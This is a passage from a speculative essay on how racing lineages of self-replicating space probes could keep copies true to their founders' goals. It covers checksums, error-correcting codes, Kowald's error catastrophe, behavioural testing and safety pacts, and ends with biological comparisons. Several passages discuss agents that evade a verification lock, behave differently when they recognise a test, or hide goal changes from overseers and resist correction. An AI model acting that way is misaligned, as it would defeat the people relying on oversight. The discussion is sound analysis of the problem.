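The greater weakness is that the seed itself has to obey the lock. A copying error might disable the lock or give the seed goals that lead it to look for a way around it. If the parent discovers the fault one year after launch, a pursuer has to fly at 53 percent of the speed of light to reach the oasis at the same time as the seed. After five years it needs 67 percent, and after ten years it needs the full speed of light. A pursuer that arrived later would find a colony already there. Over much longer distances, even a faster pursuer may never catch up. Armstrong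 and Sandberg point out that, because the universe is expanding, a group that leaves fast enough and with enough of a head start can escape for good.

The parent could make the lock harder to ignore by leaving something essential out of the seed, such as part of the plans for building new seeds, and sending it only after the checks. An altered seed would then have to work out the missing part. But once a colony has received the complete plans, it can put them into its own seeds and send no signals. Its descendants would lose nothing to missed signals, so they would have a slight advantage over colonists who kept the lock.

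### Long flights and few generations

Everything so far has assumed short hops, but Armstrong and Sandberg describe a civilization that launches probes directly at every galaxy it can reach. It would first dismantle Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors, which they estimate would take 31 years, and then use the Sun's energy to power the launches. At 99 percent of the speed of light, probes could reach more than four billion galaxies. Each probe that arrived would build a similar launch system and send probes to all the stars of its galaxy. Two or three generations of probes would be enough to reach nearly every star.

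They note that so few generations give selection far less opportunity than the short hops in Hanson's model. Fewer generations also mean far fewer checks. Colonists in the disc example would check about 5,000 times on the way to the edge, whereas a lineage that crossed the universe in three launches would check three times.

A delay before a very long flight is also easy to make up. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg considers a group that waits for a time d so that it can launch a faster ship. If the early ship flies at speed u and the later one at speed w, the later ship arrives first over a distance L when

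L/u − L/w > d

Over ten light-years at half the speed of light, a ship that leaves a year late has to fly 5 percent faster to catch up. Over a billion light-years, at close to the speed of light, it has to fly only about one part in a billion faster. At 99 percent of the speed of light, that extra speed takes about 0.000006 percent more energy. Sandberg was writing about improvements in technology, but the rule applies equally to a year spent on verification.

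Waiting can even help a weaker competitor, if it uses the time to gather resources. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources launches immediately toward a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A weaker group that launched at the same moment would take 361 years. If it first settles nearby systems and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. It has to gather resources for at least seven years, and loses its advantage if it continues for more than 40 years.

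The rule assumes that probes can still go faster, but *Space races* also sets out limits on speed from dust, radiation and the fuel needed for braking. Once both sides are at the limit, the later one cannot catch up. If two rivals launch from the same place toward the same galaxies, the one that spent a year on checks arrives a year late everywhere and gets only the galaxies where its rival's probes have failed. A side could then lose almost everything through a short delay, whereas in the disc it lost a sector.

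Lineages that start far apart would lose very little territory by checking. Suppose two of them reach opposite sides of a galaxy in the same year, and each launches directly at every star in the galaxy at nearly the speed of light. If one waits a year before launching, their meeting point halfway across moves by about half a light-year.

Verification during the flight would also work much better over these distances. A probe flying a billion light-years at 99 percent of the speed of light would arrive about ten million years later than a signal sent at its launch, if we ignore the expansion of the universe. Its makers would have nearly all of that time to decide whether to unlock it, but their signal would have to be strong enough to reach it.

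It is less clear that competitors would stick to long flights. The essay *Relativistic Colonization* objects that a probe that stays inactive until it reaches a galaxy then needs tens of thousands of years to spread through it. A rival that gathered material and copied itself on the way could arrive as a fleet and settle the whole galaxy at once. Even if it had left 10,000 years later, it might take most of a galaxy the size of the Milky Way. A year's checking before launch would hardly matter in such a contest. But the winning probes would have copied themselves many times before they arrived, so their goals could again change over many generations.

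A commenter on the essay doubted that such a fleet would be faster. To use material it passes, a probe has to accelerate the material to its own speed or slow down to collect it, and both take a great deal of energy. The commenter added that flying straight at 99 percent of the speed of light would be quicker than flying at 99.9 percent with detours for supplies. If that is right, the fastest way to reach a distant galaxy also requires checking the fewest copies.

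## How cheaply can offspring be kept true?

How long a check takes depends on what it has to find. Mistakes in the copied data that tell offspring how to behave take very little time to find and repair. A parent may also build slightly worse hardware than its own. This is harder to prevent, although a lineage in a race has strong reasons to do so. Even offspring that were copied and built correctly may change later, as they learn or as their colony improves the design, and the effects on their goals are the hardest to predict.

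### Checking copied data

*Tests of constructor theory* (2026) sets out an argument that a complex machine cannot reproduce accurately by copying its whole body directly, unless the laws of physics already contain its design. It needs a stored description of itself, separate from the machinery that carries the description out. The idea of this separation goes back to von Neumann, and it makes checking much easier. A dent in the parent's hull does not appear in the description, so the offspring does not inherit it. The description is digital data, which a parent can compare exactly with the original.

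The usual way to check a copy is with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. If the parent's program and the offspring's copy give the same checksum, they are almost certainly identical. A cryptographic hash is a strong kind of checksum, in which even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different result. A 256-bit hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a randomly corrupted copy has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching the parent's. Wiley estimated that filling the Galaxy takes about 100 billion replications. If every one of them produced a corrupted copy, the chance that any would pass the check is about one in 10⁶⁶.

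Reading the file takes longer than any other part of the check. If a seed's program fills an exabyte (a million terabytes), a colony reading a terabyte per second needs about 12 days to read it, or 17 minutes if it reads a thousand parts at once at that speed. In the earlier example, where a generation lasts 60 years, a 12-day delay would slow the lineage by about 0.05 percent and a 17-minute delay by about one part in two million. The slowdown would be even smaller if other work continued during the check.

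A checksum reveals an error but does not repair it. If the parent is still nearby, it can send the damaged part again. A seed in flight must carry spare information, and the simplest kind is extra copies. If a seed stores three copies of every bit and uses the majority value, it makes a mistake only when at least two copies of the same bit are wrong. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 10¹⁷. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so a seed should store them far enough apart that one accident cannot damage them all.

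Error-correcting codes do the same job with less memory. The Hamming code adds three check bits to every four bits of data, and each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The three checks can pass or fail in eight patterns. One pattern means nothing is wrong, and each of the others identifies one of the seven bits, which the computer then flips back. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben review such codes for a self-replicating machine on the Moon. Spacecraft already use one of these, a Reed-Solomon code that adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair any 16 wrong symbols in the block. It takes up only 14 percent more memory, compared with 200 percent more for triple copies. Spacecraft also put one code inside another, so that the outer code repairs what the inner one misses. Ellery and Eiben report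 that the resources needed for coding rise only linearly while the error rate falls exponentially.

They consider one wrong bit in 10¹⁵ a desirable target and one in a billion routinely achievable in space. Even at one in 10¹⁵, an exabyte would contain about 8,000 wrong bits. But a colony could divide the program into gigabyte blocks and use a hash of each block to find the bad ones. Recopying them would take about eight seconds at the same reading speed.

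Storage may be a greater burden than time. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, suggests storing the program in magnetic core memory, a 1950s technology that holds each bit in a tiny magnetized ring. It tolerates radiation well, and a colony could make it from simple materials. But at 1960s densities, a gigabyte would fill a cube 20 metres on a side, and an exabyte would fill 8,000 cubic kilometres. A seed with a large program would need denser memory, which may be more vulnerable to radiation and harder to manufacture.

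All these methods protect a seed's goals as well as its engines. If the goals are part of the stored program, a hash detects a change to them as easily as a change to the drawings of a fuel pump. Colonists can copy a goal exactly without understanding it. The same few minutes of checking cover both goals and engines, which removes much of the disadvantage of preserving goals in a race.

A hash shows only that two files match. If radiation alters the parent's program before the program is copied, the offspring will match its parent and still be wrong. Each colony should compare its seeds' hashes with the founder's, which is only 32 bytes long and easy to store in thousands of places. A parent could still deliberately produce different offspring by editing the program and calculating a new hash to go with it.

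### Designs that cannot survive a change

Colonists could also design seeds so that any altered copy fails. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a checksum that works as an activation key. If a new machine's program gives the wrong checksum, construction stops or the machine marks itself for disposal.

Bostrom (2004) mentions a stronger version in *The Future of Human Evolution*, citing the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. The designers encrypt the replicator's control system so that any random change is virtually certain to destroy it. If the cipher mixes the whole program together, one flipped bit turns everything into nonsense when the machine decodes it. An accidental change would then almost never delete one goal and leave the rest of the program working.

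Encryption also deals with a problem from the start of the argument, that a seed might lose its instruction to verify and launch sooner as a result. A checksum test is a separate step that a damaged seed might skip. But a seed with an encrypted program can do nothing until it decodes the program, so it has no separate verification step to lose. A colony could still decode its program and give its seeds the plain version, but it would have to do this on purpose.

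Seeds that destroy themselves slow the lineage, though perhaps only slightly. In the example from Hanson's model, losing one seed in 5,000 slows a lineage about as much as a day's delay. If error correction kept corruption rarer than that, letting the remaining corrupted seeds fail would slow colonists less than spending a day on checks.

Ordinary engineering may not be brittle enough to keep copies true by itself. Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler thought a self-replicating system built from nanomachinery could not evolve unless someone deliberately made it able to. But *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024), which presents a design for a replicator made of simple moving parts, predicts that flipping a single bit of the machine's instructions would usually have little effect, because most of the design is not critical. Adding or deleting a bit would do far more damage. A change that barely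 affects function could alter a goal without being noticed, so designers who want brittleness should build it in deliberately.

Freitas and Merkle also point out that von Neumann preferred to describe a machine by the steps for building it, and that such recipes make evolution easier. Mutations in a recipe can have large or small effects, because an early change can alter the whole result while a late one may only adjust a detail. They suggest that a blueprint, which lists the parts and where they go, would help prevent evolution.

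Ellery considers a cruder safeguard, a counter that loses one memory cell at each replication and stops the lineage when none are left. A colony that is to have two offspring in each generation needs a second counter, and he warns that a fault in that counter could cause uncontrolled replication. Limiting the number of generations is a poor choice in a race. A lineage restricted to 24 generations, with hops of ten light-years, would stop after 240 light-years, and only colonies with broken counters would keep spreading.

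Bostrom thinks that technically advanced agents could reduce copying errors to negligible levels. Ellery and Eiben are less confident. They conclude that some divergence in a growing population of replicators appears inevitable, and that coding may only slow evolution. Bostrom's view seems better supported for random errors in stored data, because it takes very little to make an undetected error extremely unlikely. But Ellery and Eiben may be right for other reasons, since coding doesn't correct badly made parts or keep a mind from changing as it learns.

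### Kowald's error catastrophe

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, the biologist Axel Kowald (2016) argued that a lineage of probes could break down even if it never miscopied any data. Machines cut, weld and measure with limited accuracy, so an offspring may come out slightly worse than its parent and then build even worse offspring. Kowald took the idea from research on ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. Ribosomes are partly made of protein, so faulty ones can make faultier ones until the cell can no longer make working proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

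His model has two equations. The first gives the quality of a probe's machinery after n generations:

S(n) = qⁿ

A perfect probe has S = 1, and q is the share of its quality that each generation passes on. The second gives the time that a probe takes to replicate:

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

Here k sets the overall pace, and S_d is the quality at which replication fails completely. As S approaches S_d, the time needed grows without limit.

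Kowald supposed that each generation loses 5 percent of its quality, so that q = 0.95, and that replication fails when quality falls to 10 percent. He set k at 425 so that the first replication takes 500 years. The stars are five light-years apart, and the probes fly at one percent of the speed of light, so each flight takes another 500 years. His equations give these results:

| Generation | Quality remaining | Replication time (years) | Distance from home (light-years) | Years since the start |
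|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 60% | 850 | 50 | 11,600 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 | 100 | 29,000 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,710 | 150 | 60,000 |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 | 200 | 144,000 |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 | 220 | 324,000 |

The 45th generation would reach 225 light-years, but its quality would be below 10 percent, so the probes never get that far. Without the loss of quality, they would have covered that distance in 45,000 years. Kowald proposed this as a reason no alien probe has reached us. The Galaxy could contain many civilizations, each surrounded by a small sphere of worn-out probes.

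The distance the probes can travel before they fail depends heavily on how much each generation loses. If the loss were 0.05 percent instead of 5 percent, they could travel about 23,000 light-years.

It depends even more on the assumption that offspring inherit all of their parents' inaccuracy. Suppose they inherit half of it and add 5 percentage points of their own. The inaccuracy is then 5 percent in the first generation, 7.5 percent in the second and 8.75 percent in the third, and it levels off near 10 percent. The total also levels off for any other fixed share of inherited inaccuracy that each generation removes. Kowald acknowledges that living cells avoid the catastrophe in a similar way, and that engineers could in principle build a probe that does too.

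A colony could remove inherited inaccuracy by measuring its tools against a standard that does not wear out. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes would prevent the catastrophe, and that precise measurement and calibration would keep manufacturing accurate. Calibration does answer Kowald's argument, but error-correcting codes do not, because the argument holds even if every bit is copied correctly. Light from a given kind of atom has the same wavelength at every star, for instance, so each colony could use it to recover the correct length of a metre instead of copying its parent's ruler.

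Suitably designed parts can also correct errors as a machine assembles them. In *Hierarchical Assembly of a Self-Replicating Spacecraft*, Langford, Ghassaei and colleagues propose building a spacecraft from 13 types of small interlocking parts, including hinges, coils, magnets and transistors. An assembler has to place each part only accurately enough for it to slot into its neighbours, because the shape of the parts corrects the remaining error. A slightly inaccurate assembler can therefore build another that is no less accurate than itself. But the design assumes a supply of finished parts, which a colony would still have to make accurately from raw rock.

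Peter Marinko, an engineer with a background in metallurgy, doubts that a colony could make everything it needs. In *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), he notes that NASA's classic study expected a replicator to make about 90 to 96 percent of its own components. The rest would come from home and include some of the hardest to make, such as semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors. A colony would need sensors to calibrate its other machines. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which are themselves made in furnaces, and repair systems also age. These problems don't show that an accurate replicator is impossible, and Marinko says that physics does not forbid one. But engineers have far less evidence about keeping factories accurate for thousands of years than about copying data.

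### Would designers in a hurry accept a breakdown?

Kowald explains the missing probes by arguing that nobody would want accurate replication, even if it were possible. A probe whose manufacturing is too inaccurate replicates slowly or not at all, but extremely accurate manufacturing also slows replication, because the probe has to reject more parts and build more inspection equipment. The first replication is fastest at an intermediate accuracy, which Kowald expects to be too low to prevent an eventual breakdown.

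He thinks designers would choose something close to it because they want results within their lifetimes. He estimates intelligent beings live a few thousand years at most, even if they have abolished ageing, and his probes would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away. Distant stars also matter less as military threats and add less to what the designers have already learned. The designers would therefore build probes that replicate quickly for a while, and would not mind if these later failed.

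The argument works for designers who want a survey of nearby stars, but much less well for colonists who care what becomes of the whole Galaxy or for artificial agents with no natural lifespan. Kowald says that a much longer lifespan would not change his point, because everyone prefers to finish a project sooner. But a project to settle the Galaxy does not finish sooner if its probes break down after 225 light-years. The argument also explains the absence of alien probes only if there are no exceptions, a weakness it shares with Sagan and Newman's.

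In Kowald's model, careful copying is an advantage in a race. Suppose one lineage checks its hardware well enough to maintain the quality of the first generation, and this lengthens each replication by 10 percent, from 500 years to 550. The careless lineage leads for four generations. The careful one overtakes it in the fifth, at 25 light-years, because the careless probes now take 630 years to replicate. Even if checking doubled the replication time to 1,000 years, the careful lineage would take the lead at 110 light-years.

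The lineage with the fastest first generation therefore soon falls behind and then dies out. Selection at a long-lasting frontier should favour hardware that is just accurate enough to keep its quality steady. Tests for fatal defects involve the same kind of compromise.

### Faults that pass every check on the data

Some construction faults could persist in a lineage without making its machines slower. Freitas and Merkle quote an example from the nanotechnology writer Chris Phoenix, in which an error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error, "even with an unchanged blueprint". The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change to the DNA. Checking a hash of the program in each generation would not detect these inherited faults, because the program would be unchanged.

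Such a fault is most serious in the testing equipment. Suppose a gauge reads slightly wrong and accepts parts that are a little too large. The colony uses it to inspect the gauges for its seeds, so those gauges pass with the same error. If a fault made a test bench accept everything, the colony would also spend less time repairing and retesting. It could then launch a little sooner, and its descendants might inherit both the fault and the advantage. In a race, such a lineage would spread until defective seeds slowed it down more than the lack of testing had sped it up.

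Colonists may not need an endless series of inspectors checking other inspectors, because von Neumann solved this problem for computing circuits. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) describes his method. He assumed that every component sometimes fails, including those that do the checking. Each signal travels along many wires at once, and after every step a set of unreliable components restores the majority value. If each component fails rarely enough, the whole circuit can be made as reliable as desired. The number of spare components needed for each working part grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size, so it about doubles when the number of parts rises from a million to a trillion. Above a certain failure rate the method stops working, because the checkers add errors faster than they remove them.

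The 2026 paper applies a related method to self-reproduction in a network of simplified artificial neurons. The machine reads each bit as the majority of several copies and then rewrites all the copies, and it can reproduce itself exactly, including this protection. For one self-reproducing run of 1,664,939 steps, the paper gives a calculated chance of failure of at most about six in ten million at one noise level.

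This largely answers the objection that infallible self-repair would require infinite energy. Colonists need only enough fairly good checkers, rather than a perfect one, but they have to carry them. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) distinguishes a replicator that corrects its own errors from one whose surroundings correct errors for it. A programmer can protect a whole simulated world from noise, but this does not show that a replicator in it could correct its own errors. A seed at another star has to bring its own means of correction and build them into its offspring.

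Checks for hardware faults should be as different as possible. If a colony measures a part with both a mechanical gauge and light, a single inherited fault is unlikely to affect both measurements. The colony can also have a new seed's factory make a test part, then compare the part with the design. Such inspections need not take long. Langford and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 of their parts would be enough to start a self-replicating system, and an inspector that examined one part per second would finish in about 28 hours. A much larger craft would take longer, but a colony could build more inspectors and check the parts as it made them.

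Hardware may also affect how a seed behaves. Ellery and Eiben want to control their lunar machines with analogue neural circuits, whose behaviour depends on the strengths, or weights, of the connections between artificial neurons. They would fix these weights in advance so that the machines cannot learn. But no two circuits come out exactly alike, so each needs some adjustment before it works properly. They call this a quandary, since they had hoped to make the weights impossible to adjust. Because the circuits vary, two seeds with identical stored weights might act differently, and colonists would have to test their behaviour as well as their data. Digital computers largely avoid this problem.

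### Learning and redesign

Writing about the future of humanity, Bostrom argues that advanced beings could prevent unwanted mutations. For example, an upload (a mind that runs as software after a detailed brain scan) might only have to verify several times that a copy is identical before running it. But he adds that this prevents mutation only in a narrow sense. An individual can develop in unforeseen ways as it grows up and pick up new ideas from others. New abilities may interact with old ones, and if minds exchange parts, a combination may have properties that none of the parts had. Bostrom doubts that even an advanced form of life could predict and avoid all such effects.

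A seed would face most of these influences. In the earlier example, it has to build an industry over 40 years in a star system that its makers knew only from a distance. Two identical seeds in different systems would learn different things, and one of them might come to interpret its goals in a new way.

A parent can stop such changes from accumulating by giving its offspring the founder's original program instead of a copy of its own mind, so that every generation starts from the same point. The offspring could receive useful knowledge, such as star maps and better mining methods, as separate files, though ideas in these files might influence it too. A larger difficulty is that a parent whose goals have changed has a reason to pass on the new ones, because goal-content integrity, an agent's tendency to protect its current goals, would lead it to replace the founder's goals with its own.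 The original program is safest if someone other than the parent can confirm that the offspring received it.

A hash can show in minutes that two programs are the same, with almost no chance of error, but no known calculation can show whether a program will keep its goals for 40 years in a strange place. Colonists would have to observe it in many simulated situations, which would give only statistical results. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one seed in 10,000 changes its goals, they would have to simulate about 30,000 lives without seeing any change. If a simulation ran a thousand times faster than real life, 40 years would take about two weeks, and a colony with enough computers could run all 30,000 at once. Even then, the results would hold only for situations like those simulated, and only if the seeds did not behave differently because they recognized a test.

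But colonists would need to do this only once for each design. After they have tested a program thoroughly, they can copy it exactly, and every later colony needs only the hash to check its copy. A lineage therefore has to repeat the laborious part of preserving its values only when it redesigns the program, which it can do as rarely as it likes.

### Safety pacts

In a footnote, Bostrom suggests making changes less dangerous through what he calls a safety pact. Before an agent modifies itself, it gives other agents it trusts the power to reverse the change if they believe it has altered the agent in a way the agent would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could even appoint a copy of itself, made before the change, and give it a fixed period to decide.

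An overseer that shares the goals it protects has an advantage over a test of behaviour. It can use its own judgement, so nobody has to list in advance every way a mind might go wrong. A colony could store an unmodified copy of the founder's mind and wake it whenever the colonists wanted to change the design of their seeds. The copy would take few resources to store, and it could examine the new design while the colony kept growing.

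The overseer would need to understand what it was judging. If a modification made the colonists much more capable, they might be able to hide a change of goals from the old copy overseeing them, or persuade it that the change was an improvement. An overseer that studied enough to keep up with them might change in the process. It would also need real power over the colony's machinery, because colonists who liked their new goals would have reason to resist losing them. A fixed review period would catch only the changes that appeared within it. A one-year pact would miss a shift that took 30 years to appear, but a 30-year pact would delay the launch of any seeds that depended on the result.

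Pacts would therefore work best for small changes, made one at a time, where the overseer is nearly as capable as the agent it oversees. A lineage could still change a great deal through many small steps if each overseer approved the next step. To prevent this, the colonists could let the founder's original copy judge every step, but with each step it would fall further behind the agents it was judging in capability.

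### Freezing the design

Colonists could avoid most of these problems by never changing the design of their seeds. How much they would lose depends on whether technology is still improving.

Checking that offspring are exact copies takes relatively little time, but a frozen design soon becomes a handicap. If rivals discover how to make their lineages 10 percent faster, colonists who refuse the improvement fall behind by about as much as if they had added six years of checks to every 60-year generation. That is far more than they would lose by checking data or hardware. They could also miss better shielding or better ways to verify their offspring. Exact copies also share every weakness, so a flaw that the founder overlooked, which might be in the goals, would be present in every seed.

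Colonists can keep launching an old design while they test a new one, so slow testing need not delay launches. If a redesign would make the lineage 1 percent faster and testing takes ten years, the colonists lose 1 percent of ten years' progress, or about five weeks, and they lose it only once. A month-long check in every generation would delay them more than that by the second generation. Colonists in a race can therefore test minor improvements for a long time with little loss, and they have reason to hurry only when the improvement is large.

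They could also leave redesign to a few trusted places and send out the results. In the example, the frontier moves at a sixth of the speed of light, so a signal can catch up with it. An improved design that leaves home when the frontier is 1,000 light-years away reaches it 1,200 years later, at 1,200 light-years from home. Colonies could check that the design came from home, but anyone who took over the source could change the goals of the whole lineage. Freitas and Merkle advise against replicators that take in information from many sources or exchange parts of their programs. Ellery and Eiben would have their machines receive messages but never send any to one another. Delays would also make central redesign less useful as the lineage spread over thousands of light-years.

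Hanson's model assumes that technology has nearly stopped improving, so colonists in the kind of race he describes would lose very little speed by freezing their design. They could settle on a well-tested program and copy it exactly for thousands of generations. A seed would still have to adapt to the system where it landed, but it could use methods its makers had tested, and its offspring could start again from the original program.

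Bostrom objects that stopping unwanted variants from ever appearing might require a completely static society that bans experiments, enhancement and social reorganization, and that such a "fossilized world" seems undesirable in itself. He also argues that prevention would not work as the only defence, because some people already have preferences that would let them outcompete everyone else even if no new variants appeared.

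These objections are strong against a policy for humanity, but weaker against a founder that launches its own seeds. Such a founder can begin with identical copies, so its lineage need not contain hidden competitors at the start, although it may meet other lineages later. Freezing the program that seeds carry also does not require banning change everywhere. The people or machines living at an oasis could learn, argue and reorganize their society as they liked, provided that any seeds they launched carried the original program.

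Freezing the seeds would then keep the frontier faithful, but most of the territory lies behind the frontier, where colonists would have thousands or millions of years to develop after their last launch. An exact copy of the founder's program would start them with the right goals. If the founder wanted them to pursue those goals for all that time, they would also need some way to keep later learning and redesign from changing those goals.

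## What happens in living populations when speed competes with accuracy?

Many organisms copy themselves in a race with others of their kind. A virus that copies its genes sooner than its rivals reaches more cells, and a plant that seeds early may take the open ground. Biologists have measured how this pressure affects copying accuracy in viruses, bacteria and simulated species. Space colonists would be able to copy their data far more accurately and improve their designs by engineering instead of waiting for a lucky mutation, so each result needs checking before we apply it to colonists.

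### Proofreading takes time

A cell copies DNA by pairing each base, or letter, of the old strand with its partner. The right base binds more strongly than a wrong one, but the difference is too small to explain how accurately cells copy. According to *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics in Biochemical Systems and Its Application*, binding strength alone would produce one error in every 10,000 to 100,000 letters, but plants and animals make about one in a billion. John Hopfield explained the gap in 1974 with kinetic proofreading, and Jacques Ninio reached the same explanation independently. *Kinetic Proofreading Can Enhance Specificity in a Nonenzymatic DNA Strand Displacement Network* describes it as a process in which a cell uses the same small difference several times in a row.

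A newly bound base has to wait before it becomes a permanent part of the copy. Some bases fall off during the wait, and wrong ones fall off sooner. The remaining bases then move to another wait through a step that uses energy and can't easily run backwards. If each wait removes 99 percent of the wrong bases, two waits remove 99.99 percent.

How well this works depends on the length of the wait. Suppose right bases fall off at a rate of one per second and wrong ones at 100 per second. If bases move on after about a hundredth of a second, 99 percent of the right ones get through, but so do half the wrong ones. If they move on after about a second, only 1 percent of the wrong ones get through, but half the right ones fall off too and the cell has to try again, so greater accuracy takes more time and energy.

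*Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* argues that speed trades off against accuracy only when a system is at its limits. A system below its limits can become faster or more accurate without giving anything up. But the paper also finds that real proofreading systems have evolved quite close to these limits.

Cells also check some DNA after the copying machinery has moved on, much as a parent colony might check a seed's program during the flight. Lecture slides by the biologist Paul Sniegowski (2017) give an error rate of one in 100,000 when a DNA strand is first assembled, one in ten million after an enzyme cuts out mismatched letters at the growing end, and one in a billion after this later repair.

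### A more accurate poliovirus

Poliovirus stores its genes in RNA, a relative of DNA, and copies them with an enzyme called a polymerase. In the G64S variant, a single changed amino acid makes the polymerase more accurate. Virologists found this variant by growing poliovirus in ribavirin, a drug that causes extra mutations.

Fitzsimmons, Woods and colleagues (2018), in *A speed–fidelity trade-off determines the mutation rate and virulence of an RNA virus*, tested whether the variant's extra accuracy slows it down. They infected human cells with equal amounts of the variant and the ordinary virus, moved the offspring to fresh cells every eight hours, and tracked the proportions of the two for six rounds. The variant's fitness was 0.78, relative to 1 for the ordinary virus. In closely timed single infections, the variant also multiplied more slowly.

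The team measured both viruses at several doses of ribavirin and estimated that harmful mutations reduce the ordinary virus's fitness by 0.137 and the variant's by only 0.037. Accurate copying therefore preserved about a tenth of the variant's fitness, but the variant still lost because its slowness reduced its fitness by more than that.

Earlier researchers had suspected a different handicap, that an accurate virus produces too few mutations to adapt. In *Increased Fidelity Reduces Poliovirus Fitness and Virulence under Selective Pressure in Mice*, Pfeiffer and Kirkegaard (2005) gave both viruses the same weakening mutation, which either could undo by mutating back. The accurate virus could not compete even with a tenfold head start. Fitzsimmons and colleagues object that tests of this kind mostly measure how often one useful mutation turns up, and leave out the harm that other mutations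 do. When they let both viruses adapt over many rounds, the ordinary one improved slightly faster in human cells, but the accurate one improved faster in mouse cells.

Experiments in live mice tested more directly whether the accurate variant is less deadly because it is slower or because it mutates less. A mutation elsewhere in the genome that made the variant faster also made it nearly as deadly as the ordinary virus. A pair of mutations that restored the ordinary error rate, but little of the speed, made it only slightly more deadly. Speed therefore seems to matter much more to this virus than a supply of mutations.

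The team also bred the viruses for speed by collecting offspring after four and a half hours, in the middle of their growth. Within 15 rounds, the accurate variant had mutated back to the ordinary form in all five lines. The team then altered three letters of the gene so that the virus could not easily mutate back, and ran the experiment for 50 rounds. In four of the five lines, two other mutations appeared that together raised the error rate again.

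A second accurate variant, K359H, picked up new mutations within one or two rounds. The table gives the speed of each purified polymerase and how strongly it favours the right letter over a wrong one.

| Polymerase | Letters added per second | Preference for the right letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37 | 8,800 to 1 |
| K359H | 4 | 40,000 to 1 |
| K359H with I331F | 8.5 | 11,000 to 1 |
| K359H with P356S | 9.8 | 13,000 to 1 |
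| K359H with both | 17 | 3,500 to 1 |

Each addition to K359H made it faster and less accurate. But the version with both additions is still slower and less accurate than the ordinary polymerase, so a less accurate polymerase isn't always a faster one. We would expect this if the trade-off is strict only for systems at their limits, and the ordinary polymerase is much closer to its limit than these mutants are.

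The poliovirus experiment shows that selection for speed can undo accuracy within a few rounds when accuracy takes up a noticeable share of each generation. It takes up such a share in a virus because copying genes is a large part of reproducing. A colony with a 60-year generation could copy its program at full speed and then check it in minutes, whereas a polymerase has to check each letter as it adds it. The result is therefore weak evidence that colonists would stop checking their data. It is more relevant to slow tests, such as watching each seed's behaviour for ten years before launch.

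### When selection lowers the mutation rate

The geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why the mutation rate does not evolve to zero. Most mutations with any effect are harmful, so a more accurate copier has healthier offspring. *Does Mutation Rate Depend on Itself?* gives the classic formula for the damage. If each offspring receives U new harmful mutations on average, then a very large population settles at a mean fitness of about

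e^(−U)

compared with a population free of mutations. With one harmful mutation in every ten offspring, the loss is 9.5 percent. Surprisingly, it makes no difference how harmful each mutation is. Selection removes severe mutations quickly, while mild ones stay longer and become more common, and the two effects cancel.

Lee Altenberg, Uri Liberman and Marcus Feldman have proved general versions of the reduction principle. It applies to a population that has reached a balance between mutation and selection in an unchanging environment. In such a population, a new gene that lowers all mutation rates will spread, and one that raises them will die out. Under these conditions, evolution favours accuracy until something else stops it, such as the time and energy that accuracy takes.

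### When selection raises it

The principle does not apply to a population that still has a lot of room to improve. Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) has followed 12 lines of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one ancestor, for more than 70,000 generations. Three lines became hypermutators within the first 10,000 generations, and six had by generation 50,000. In a hypermutator, a broken repair gene typically raises the mutation rate about a hundredfold.

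The LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates* explains how such a fault can spread despite being harmful. The ancestor made about one copying error per 2,000 offspring, so even at a hundred times that rate, most offspring have no new mutations. Harmful mutations reduce a hypermutator's fitness by about 1 percent. Selection keeps removing hypermutators, but new ones keep appearing because a fault in any of a dozen or so genes can produce one. At any time, hypermutators might make up 0.05 percent of the population.

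Each hypermutator is a hundred times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next useful mutation, so as a group they have about a 5 percent chance of producing the next winner. If one does, its descendants take over, and they inherit the broken repair gene along with the useful mutation, a process biologists call hitchhiking. After 14 such takeovers, the chance that a hypermutator has won at least one is just over half. Once hypermutators are common, normal cells can rarely displace them, because nearly all improvements arise in hypermutators.

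Hypermutators' advantage shrinks as improvements become harder to find. *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population* (Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) traced a mutation in one LTEE line that raised the error rate about 150-fold. Two lineages later evolved mutations that reduced the error rate by 40 to 60 percent, which cut the fitness loss it caused from about 1 percent to 0.5 percent. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* found that mutation had slowed in three of the six hypermutator lines.

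Other experiments suggest that very high error rates do little for adaptation over longer periods. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) engineered strains with four mutation rates and let them evolve for 3,000 generations. Moderate increases sped up adaptation, but some populations with the highest rates adapted less well, and their mutation rates then fell sharply. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment*, bacteria that started with a mutation rate 140 times that of ordinary bacteria were no fitter than them after 900 days, and their mutation rates had converged on the ordinary level. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports that as *E. coli* evolved tolerance to ethanol, mutation rates fell quickly whenever the ethanol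 concentration stayed constant.

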